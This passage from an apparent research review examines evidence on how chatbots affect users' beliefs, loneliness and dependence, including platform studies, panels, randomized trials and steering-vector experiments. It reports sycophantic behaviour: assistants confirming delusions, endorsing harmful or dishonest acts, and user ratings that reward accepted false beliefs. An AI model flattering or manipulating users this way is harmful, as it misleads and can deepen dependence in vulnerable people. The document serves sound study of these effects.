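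The survey was more useful as a check on the labels. For about 400 people, the researchers had survey answers as well as conversations that were mostly in English. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labelled as showing affection, support-seeking and loneliness. The labels therefore pick up something that users recognise in themselves. This makes them a reasonable way to find people to study more closely, which is probably the best use of such records.

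### What could distort a user, and what did

Anthropic's study covers more kinds of influence than OpenAI's, but it doesn't follow anyone over time. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is how much a conversation risks leading to any of these outcomes.

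Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each of three kinds of distortion. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred.

| Category | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs that it had occurred |
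|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in some category, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all use. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude could distort a user's view of reality, while outright invention was rare. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, got it, and built on it, and the claims became more extreme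 as the conversation went on.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations that scored higher on these factors mostly had more disempowerment potential, but the same model made both ratings from the same transcript, so its errors could account for some of the association.

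None of this measures whether users changed. Suppose the man who shouted at his sister repeatedly asks Claude who was in the wrong, and Claude calls her toxic. The transcript counts as potential value judgment distortion whether he believes Claude or closes the app and phones her to apologise. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the study measures something close to propensity but does not measure efficacy.

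The last column of the table comes closest to measuring a change. It relies on users saying something revealing in the same conversation, such as that Claude had opened their eyes or that a message it drafted had been a mistake. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a likely lower bound, since most people who regret following advice don't come back to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate rates this low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. Users' beliefs also weren't measured before the conversation, so someone who seems to have adopted a conspiracy theory may already have believed it.

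The validation figures don't rule out errors of this size. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe.

### What users rewarded

To look further back than December, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, as mentioned earlier, but stayed below 10%. People had started to bring Claude more personal topics, but the share also rose within the six riskiest topics, so the change of subject can't explain all of the increase. The rise also took several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a jump on its release.

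A change in who leaves feedback could explain more of the rise. Suppose 100 rated conversations in one month include 5 with disempowerment potential and 50 complaints about broken code. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues consider this kind of shift one of several possible causes, along with users growing more comfortable revealing that they are vulnerable.

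The ratings bear more directly on learned influence. Flagged conversations in all three categories got an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, but well below average where there were signs, often including regret, of distorted actions or value judgments. A reward computed from these ratings would therefore favour conversations in which people seem to have accepted something false and penalise those in which they noticed they had been misled.

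The method itself produces part of this pattern. When a user thanks Claude for opening his eyes, his thanks are counted as a sign of a changed belief, but they also suggest he is inclined to press thumbs-up, just as a user who says he regrets a message is inclined to press thumbs-down. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful one. So, as in Cheng's experiment, users may have pressed thumbs-up for some reason other than the change in belief.

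Such a push may not survive the rest of training. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering replies much. At least on these prompts, the reward model didn't have the bias of the raw ratings, but it didn't correct for that bias either.

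### Which came first

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. The companions may make these people feel worse, or people who already feel worse may turn to companions. A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can at least show which came first.

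The largest panel on this question so far, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026, in *Psychological Science*), surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had used them for these purposes in each wave. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

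A cross-lagged panel model is the standard way to ask which of two things came first. It predicts each one from both of their earlier values:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + noise

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + noise

Both b and d can be above zero. If b is, people who use chatbots more end up lonelier than others who started out equally lonely, and if d is, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more than others who started with the same level of use.

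In Folk and Dunn's data, loneliness predicted later chatbot use, whether it was measured as emotional isolation or as low social connection. More chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but it did not significantly predict lower social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the difference makes sense because social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months.

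Measurement noise could also explain this result. Suppose nobody's loneliness or chatbot use changes, but lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two traits. If the loneliness question has a reliability of 0.6 and the usage question one of 0.8, the model above still gives b a value of about 0.16 in standard deviations. This happens because a noisy answer measures loneliness imperfectly, so chatbot use provides extra information about how lonely someone is. With a loneliness measure whose reliability is 0.9, the false effect shrinks to 0.05.

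*Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* (Mund, Johnson and Nestler, 2021) describes the underlying fault as mixing differences between people with changes within a person. The usual remedy is a random-intercept model, which estimates an average for each person. Researchers can use it to test whether people who use a chatbot more than is normal for them in one month are later lonelier than is normal for them. The model needs at least three waves of data, and it removes the influence of traits that stay constant and have constant effects. Folk and Dunn report their findings in similar terms, with increased use predicting increased loneliness. But noise can affect these deviations in the same way, so an effect is somewhat suspect if it appears on a single question but not on a broader, steadier measure. Asking several questions about emotional isolation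 would show whether Dunn's explanation is right.

Neither version of the model can account for causes that change over time. If the man's marriage is slowly failing, he might ask a chatbot in spring whether he should leave, which counts as social use, then move into a flat on his own in autumn and feel isolated. The marriage would have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness, even though the chatbot use came first. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* points out that shared causes that persist from one wave to the next tend to produce significant but false cross-lagged effects, even in random-intercept models.

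Folk and Dunn did better on this than the platform studies because they asked about major life events, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. These events did not predict more chatbot use later on, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But a list of events doesn't capture a slowly failing marriage or a depression that deepens over a year, and these might have mattered more.

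The model also assumes that the surveys were timed well enough to detect the effect. Because they were four months apart, the model can't show which of two events in June came first, and it would miss an effect that takes two years to appear. More than half the participants also missed at least one survey. If those who grew loneliest were the most likely to stop answering, the estimates would be off by an unknown amount.

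Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots looks fairly solid, since it held on both measures, but the finding that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker. Even if it is correct, the panel data can't show whether a particular assistant is responsible, let alone how its training contributed, because the panel grouped all chatbots together.

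### What outside researchers can get

Outside researchers could already run a panel like Folk and Dunn's, but they would struggle to repeat the studies by OpenAI and Anthropic because suitable conversations are hard to get. Both companies' researchers have published the prompts behind their labels, so anyone can apply the same labels to other conversations. Anthropic says outsiders usually rely either on analyses the companies publish, which tend to cover questions the companies chose, or on public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. It considers neither sufficient and has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude usage with the privacy-preserving tool that Anthropic's own teams use.

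That is an improvement, but it may not help much with following users over time. Sharma and colleagues used an earlier version of the same tool from inside the company, and privacy restrictions still limited them to one conversation at a time. To trace influence, an outsider would need each user's conversations in order, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a record of which model version wrote each reply. Even a company may no longer have some of these records. OpenAI's study kept the labels but not the conversations, and Anthropic stores ordinary chats only for a limited period. A company that wants to trace influence later has to decide which records to keep before its users change.

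Outside researchers can work without the companies' help by recruiting volunteers who share their chat histories and answer regular surveys, including questions about their lives. This would provide the information about life events that OpenAI lacked and the transcripts that Folk and Dunn lacked. But people willing to share intimate conversations probably differ from typical users, and the users of most interest are rare. If one user in 1,000 had regular emotional conversations with an assistant and was becoming more dependent on it, a panel of 2,149 people would include about two such users.

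## Randomized trials of chatbot use, including the OpenAI–MIT study

Platform records and panels don't establish whether heavy use changes people or whether people who are already changing use assistants more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to settle this with a randomized trial, run as a companion to the study of ChatGPT's records. The researchers have published two accounts of the results. The later one contradicts much of the earlier one on the effects of the chatbot's design, but both report that people who used the chatbot more fared worse.

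### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode and a subject of conversation. People typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with an "engaging" voice that was more emotionally expressive. They were told to discuss personal matters, told to discuss non-personal ones, or allowed to talk about anything. The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine combinations, or cells, with about 109 people in each.

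The researchers used the four questionnaires described earlier to measure loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the MIT Media Lab, they registered their plan in advance and designed the trial to show how particular product features and types of use affect people.

Participants mostly did what the researchers asked and little more. Phang and colleagues count 31,857 conversations, a little over one per person per day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Some heavy users in OpenAI's platform study may well have talked to ChatGPT for longer than that in a single day.

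### Two accounts of the results

In the March 2025 version, people who used voice initially seemed less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but the difference shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavier users. In every condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and to socialize less.

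A later abstract appears on the MIT Media Lab's website under a slightly different title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions on the outcomes, although the conditions did change how both the chatbot and the participants behaved in conversation. It still reports a link with time spent using the chatbot, but words it more carefully: people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also showed more dependence and problematic use.

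Readers may still see the first account on its own. A 404 Media article about a later study of students quoted the March finding that chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

The later abstract doesn't explain why the results changed. One possible reason is the number of comparisons. Comparing each voice with text, and each prescribed type of conversation with open-ended conversation, gives four comparisons per outcome and 16 in all. If no condition had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 56%. The tests aren't independent, since lonely people also tend to socialize less, so the true chance is probably lower. But the March version also tested whether effects differed between light and heavy users, which added opportunities for a false positive.

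A second possible reason is that the researchers controlled for how long people used the chatbot. In their summary of the trial, Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better well-being when usage time was controlled for. Controlling for usage time can make voice appear to affect well-being when it does not.

### Time was not assigned

The researchers assigned voice or text at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link between time spent talking and loneliness is only a correlation. Longer conversations could make people lonelier, perhaps by replacing time with friends. But as in Folk and Dunn's panel, a change in someone's life, such as a close friend moving away, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

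*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports the opposite link, from a week-long experiment with a control group. Among the people who talked to the chatbot, those who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. The result was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.046), and the number of words per message made no detectable difference. The two studies used different chatbots, ran for different lengths of time and measured use differently, so both correlations could be real, but neither shows what would happen if the same person talked for longer.

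Controlling for time can cause a different problem by distorting the comparison between voice and text, which the researchers did randomize. In a hypothetical trial, voice has no effect on loneliness, but everyone talks for two minutes longer by voice than by text. Participants with a greater need to talk also spend longer with either version and end the month lonelier, with loneliness 0.05 points higher for every extra minute a person is inclined to talk.

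Suppose a text user and a voice user both average seven minutes a day. The voice user would have typed for only five minutes, so on average he has less need to talk than the text user and scores 0.1 points lower on loneliness. Adjusting for time in a regression would make voice appear to reduce loneliness by 0.1 points, although voice has no effect in this example.

If T is the number of minutes and Y is loneliness at the end, the adjusted comparison is

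E[Y(voice) | T(voice) = 7] − E[Y(text) | T(text) = 7]

The people who talk for seven minutes when given voice aren't the same people who type for seven minutes when given text, so comparing them undoes the randomization. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, one that the treatment may have changed. Sorting people into light and heavy users after assignment has the same flaw, so the March claim that the benefits of voice faded with heavy use is no more reliable than the claim that voice had benefits.

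The March result could still be true. Voice might have helped people while longer conversations cancelled the benefit. To separate those two effects, researchers would have to assign conversation time as well as voice, or assume that nothing else affects both time and loneliness, which is hard to believe here. The plain difference between the groups is a better measure of what a voice feature does to the people who get it, because it includes any effect of talking longer.

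Dependence has a further version of this problem because the researchers first measured it after a week of use, when the voice could already have had an effect. Suppose the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.3 standard deviations in the first week and had no effect after that, so the difference remained at the end. An analysis that adjusted for the first-week score could remove most of that difference. If each point in the first week predicted 0.8 points at the end, the adjusted effect would be only 0.06 standard deviations. For dependence, researchers should compare the final scores directly, or adjust only for traits they measured before anyone used the chatbot.

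### How small an effect could the trial detect?

"No significant effects" could mean that the conditions made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. A power calculation helps to tell these apart. It gives the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. For a comparison between two groups of n people,

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

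The result is in standard deviations of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the goal of detecting a real effect 80% of the time. The square root reflects how much the averages of two groups differ by chance.

With 981 people, the formula gives these figures:

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
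| One cell with another, such as engaging voice and text in personal conversations | 109 | 0.38 |
| One mode with another, over all kinds of conversation | 327 | 0.22 |
| Whether the effect of a voice differs between two kinds of conversation | 109 in each of four cells | 0.54 |
| One mode with another, among the heaviest tenth of users | About 33 | 0.69 |

The last line is optimistic. If voice made people talk for longer, the heaviest voice users and the heaviest text users would be different kinds of people, so comparing them would also give a biased result.

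An effect of 0.22 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the population to about the 59th percentile. That would be a modest change for one person but a big one across all users of a popular assistant. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,568 people in each group.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic for loneliness and socializing, which the researchers measured before the trial began. Much of the variation in final loneliness comes from how lonely people were at the start, and an analysis can adjust for that. If the first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment would reduce the noise by 40% and the detectable difference between modes from 0.22 to about 0.13. The trial may therefore have been able to detect fairly small effects on loneliness, but it was less sensitive to effects on dependence, which has no true starting score.

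The later account makes it unlikely that the voices had large average effects on loneliness over a month of light use. It provides much less evidence about small effects, and very little about large effects on a few people. Reporting the range of effects that the data can't exclude would be more informative than reporting that none was significant.

A trial can also miss an effect by measuring something else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a 28-day study with OpenAI, found that people's preferences shifted towards AI listeners when conversations turned personal.

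### People who left

Only 39% of the people recruited completed the trial. Those who left after using their assigned chatbot, for example after a week with a neutral voice, could bias the comparison between conditions, because the condition may have made them leave. Those who left before learning their condition only make the sample less typical, since the people who remain have more patience for daily tasks.

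The bias can be hard to notice because it can occur even when both groups have the same completion rate. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people get voice and 1,000 get text, and neither affects loneliness. Half of each group have a bad month, which makes them one standard deviation lonelier than the rest. In the text group, 40% of both kinds of people finish the study. In the voice group, 48% of those having a bad month finish, because they like having someone to talk to, but only 32% of the others do. Each group ends up with 400 people, but 60% of the remaining voice users have had a bad month, compared with half of the text users. Voice users therefore appear 0.1 standard deviations lonelier.

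Comparing the two groups' starting scores wouldn't reveal this, because the bad month came later. The best remedy is to keep surveying people after they stop using the chatbot and to analyse them in the group they were assigned to (intention-to-treat analysis). This requires paying people for the surveys whether or not they chat. If some people still stop responding, researchers can calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports a partial check of this kind, which repeated the analyses with people who hadn't completed all seven days.

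If most of the missing 61% left after assignment, no calculation of this sort could be very reassuring. The figure of 981 is therefore a better guide to the trial's precision than to whether its results are biased.

### A trial with a control group

Everyone in the OpenAI–MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare versions of the chatbot but couldn't separate the effect of using a chatbot from changes that would have happened anyway.

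Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to exchange text messages with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games without a chatbot. Both groups did their assigned activity for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, gave recorded interviews on the first and last days, and earned a base payment of $110 for completing the study.

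The surveys included a 20-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale and an 18-item measure of social health, which included items on whether people felt they belonged in their community. The researchers also asked people how much Replika or the word games had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends.

They found no significant overall effect of Replika on people's social health or relationships. They had asked participants to use the chatbot for at least three and a half hours in total (ten minutes a day for three weeks), which is more time than the average participant in the OpenAI–MIT trial spent with ChatGPT. But the trial was small, with about 91 people in each group. By the formula above, the smallest effect it could detect was 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.25 if starting scores removed 40% of the noise. The result is a reason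 to doubt that a few weeks with a companion chatbot transforms most people's social lives, but it doesn't rule out an effect as large as those sought in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted social connection more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. According to the abstract of the version published in October 2025, lonelier people did not see the chatbot as more humanlike. The researchers propose that wanting connection leads people to treat the chatbot as a person, which lets it affect their dealings with other people.

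That is plausible, but the random assignment doesn't support it. The researchers didn't assign people to want company or to see a mind in Replika, so this part of the study is correlational, like the link with time in the OpenAI–MIT trial. The effects were also self-reported, and the persuasion experiments showed how unreliable people's own impressions can be. The size of an effect was scored as the answer's distance from 4, the neutral point on a seven-point scale, so both help and harm counted. A person who tends to tick high numbers would score high both on seeing Replika as humanlike and on its reported effect. The comparison with word games is better evidence, and it showed no effect.

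Word games are a sensible control because they also take up ten minutes a day, on a screen, as part of a study. Guingrich and Graziano mention an earlier trial in which the control group instead used AI and the internet as they normally would. As more people use assistants anyway, that design increasingly measures the effect of adding one more chatbot. Asking the control group to give up their assistants avoids this problem, but they may miss them, which could affect their mood.

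### Reaching heavy users

Neither trial provides much evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours a day. If researchers assigned people to use one that heavily, few would comply for long, and those who did would be exposed to the harm the trial was meant to detect. Paying people who are already heavy users to cut down is easier to defend. Economists have run similar trials with Facebook, paying people to deactivate their accounts for several weeks.

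A company could invite its heaviest users to join a study of assistants and well-being. Those who agreed would complete baseline surveys, and a random half would then be offered money to use the assistant less. If one in ten of the 6,000 people in OpenAI's heavy-user cohort had joined, each group would have had 300 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations. The OpenAI–MIT trial had similar sensitivity when comparing modes, but the groups in this study could differ by an hour of use a day.

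Some people would accept the offer and then carry on as before. Researchers shouldn't drop them or compare only those who managed to cut down, because those people chose to do so. They can instead compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, and divide by the difference in use:

effect of one more hour a day = (mean outcome with offer − mean outcome without) / (mean hours with offer − mean hours without)

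If the offer cut average use from 2 hours a day to 1.5, and loneliness ended up 2 points lower on a 0–100 scale, the estimate would be 4 points of loneliness for each daily hour. The researchers would then have partly randomized time spent, which was only a correlate in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

The calculation works only if the offer affects loneliness solely by changing how much time people spend with the assistant. Extra money might cheer people up, so the other group should receive the same amount without having to cut down. People might also switch to a rival's chatbot, which would make the reduction look larger than it was, so the surveys need to cover other assistants. The estimate applies only to people whose use changed because of the money. People who depend heavily on an assistant might refuse any reasonable sum, and the trial would then miss those most important to study.

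Researchers should tell heavy users in advance that they may be asked to use the assistant less and that this could be unpleasant. The researchers needn't say whether they expect loneliness to rise or fall. A company could avoid refusals by secretly limiting some heavy users' access and observing the effects, but accepting an app's terms of service doesn't mean agreeing to an experiment on one's mood, and some of these users may be relying on the assistant in a crisis. If outside researchers run the trial, the company can send the invitations itself, so that the researchers learn who the heavy users are only after those people agree.

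A large payment for cutting down on chatbot use gets more people to do it, but it also makes it harder for someone short of money to stop when the trial is hurting them. Researchers can ease that pressure by paying for each day of reduced use and letting people return to normal use while keeping what they have earned. They should keep paying for surveys whether or not participants return to normal use, which would also limit dropout.

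Reducing use gradually is safer than stopping overnight. Researchers should keep people in acute crisis out of the trial, give everyone else a person to contact, and decide beforehand what level of distress would end someone's participation. These precautions would exclude some of the users most at risk, so the results would probably understate the effects on them, whether good or bad.

The trial would also have to last long enough to separate the effect of using the assistant from the effect of losing it. A woman who has talked to ChatGPT every night for a year may feel worse in her first week of using it less, even if she feels better by the sixth. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano checked whether people were still using Replika or playing the word games. A similar follow-up would show whether people went back to their old habits once the payments stopped.

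Even then, the trial would measure the effect of time spent with the assistant as a whole, and a harmful effect could come from flattery, a warm voice, or staying up too late.

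## Randomized trials that change how the assistant behaves

Researchers can find out which behaviour causes an effect by varying how the assistant talks while giving all participants roughly the same amount of conversation. This design is also closer to the question about training, because training changes a model's behaviour and affects hours of use only through that behaviour.

Fixing the schedule in advance avoids the bias that comes from adjusting for usage time afterwards, because the groups still differ only by chance. But if flattery made people talk for twice as long, a trial that gave everyone ten minutes a day would miss the effects of the extra time. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking participants whether they would use the assistant again.

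### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

The easiest way to change a behaviour is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation begins. Outside researchers can use one on a commercial model without access to its parameters. But participants can get the model to depart from these instructions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, such as by telling the model to act more like a tool. The behaviour of prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale. In a trial, participants who did this would be choosing their own treatment.

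Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the behaviour, which makes the behaviour harder for a user to undo. It is the closest of these methods to what companies do. Meta's test of the heart reward, for example, compared models trained in different ways. However, researchers need a separate training run for each strength of the behaviour, and the training may change other abilities, as when training models to be warmer made them give wrong answers more often.

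A steering vector changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. Researchers can use one vector to produce a behaviour at many strengths. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, requests for a different style moved a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point. But researchers need a model whose parameters they can download, so those outside the companies can't use this method on ChatGPT or Claude.

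### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer.

Kirk and colleagues made one for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to control relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talk about itself and signs of personal investment in the user. They proceeded in four steps:

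1. They had language models write thousands of test conversations, pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
2. They left the model's own parameters alone and adjusted only the vector, v, until adding it made the seeking replies more likely and the avoiding replies less likely. Subtracting it had to do the reverse.
3. They repeated this at different layers and kept the vector that best combined a strong effect on behaviour with little loss of coherence. It acts at layer 31.
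4. During each conversation, they added v to the activations after multiplying it by a number, λ, which sets the strength of the trait.

In the second step, the quantity to increase is

margin(v) = log [P(seeking | a + v) / P(seeking | a)] − log [P(avoiding | a + v) / P(avoiding | a)]

where a stands for the activations at the chosen layer and P is the probability that the model writes the reply in question. The margin is high when the vector favours the seeking reply over the avoiding one, compared with the unsteered model. Training raises margin(v) and lowers margin(−v), so the same vector works in both directions.

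In the fourth step, the calculation is

steered activations = a + λv

If the activations were just two numbers, (5, 3), and v were (2, −1), a λ of 0.5 would change them to (6, 2.5). A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

Kirk and colleagues tested the steering doses (values of λ) on 297 people. The model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with no significant trend in its coherence. Steering also gave finer control than prompting. Raising λ by one unit raised an automated score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points, whereas an equivalent step in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

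The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The main trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but participants with the warmer models probably still got more agreement. Any effect on them could come from the warmth, the agreement or both.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

For the larger trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or public policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who started, 91% finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

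The researchers borrowed a distinction from the study of addiction between liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

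The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change in the difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster at higher doses |
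| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster at higher doses |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged, since people enjoyed the warm model less as the weeks passed but grew more attached to it. The decline in liking is well supported by more than 37,000 ratings. The growth in wanting is less certain because it came mostly from the last week. People were then about to lose the model for good, so the question about sadness may have meant something different to them. The extra growth at higher doses was also only just significant (p = 0.045).

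A behavioural test gave mixed support. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately warm models but also high for the coldest one, and the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall.

The researchers also found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one, the estimate was one more person for every 11. These figures count anyone who showed the pattern, however slightly, so they are better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people became dependent.

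The appeal of a warm assistant mostly fades with use. A company that trained its assistant mainly on ratings from first conversations would therefore reward warmth much more than if it used ratings from people who had used the assistant for a month.

### The shape of the dose response

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as the strength of a behaviour increases. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

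outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

The first two terms alone would give a straight line, with each increase in warmth having the same effect. For most measures, b₁ was positive and at least one of b₂ and b₃ was negative, so the curve rose, flattened and then turned down. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Because the researchers tested only five doses, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

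An audit that compared only an ordinary model with an extremely warm one could therefore find little difference and miss a larger effect in between. The curve also suggests that training on user ratings would make a cold model warmer but stop short of the most extreme warmth, which users rate lower. An assistant can have the level of warmth that affects people most without seeming strange or excessive.

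After a month, people who used the warm models were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. This effect, by contrast, kept rising with the dose. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

### No gain in wellbeing

Participants completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. Compared with the cold models, the warm models changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

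These null results are much more informative than those of the smaller OpenAI–MIT trial, because the intervals make even an average effect of 0.15 implausible. The results don't rule out a large effect on a few people, or one that takes more than a month to appear.

People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one (by about 2.5 points out of 100), but this benefit also faded. Those who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did no harm and that the policy conversations did some good. This is only a suggestion, because it relies on a comparison with people who had a single session, and they hadn't randomized people between the single-session and month-long trials.

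### How often deployed models side with the user

Cheng's experiments, which supplied the first evidence that flattery changes people and pleases them, also included a survey of existing models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and calculated what they call the action endorsement rate:

replies that endorse the user's action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

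On open-ended requests for advice, the models affirmed people's actions on average 48 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. When statements described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed them 47% of the time on average. The third test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The headline finding that AI affirms people's actions 49% more often than humans do appears to be the average of 48, 47 and 51.

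The formula leaves out replies that were neutral or endorsed the action only by implication. For a typical model, these made up about 70% of the replies to requests for advice. Suppose a model answers 3,027 requests, endorsing the user in 700, rejecting the user's action in 185 and taking no clear side in the rest. Its endorsement rate would be 79%, although it endorsed the user in only 23% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues tried other ways of counting and still found that models endorsed people more than humans did.

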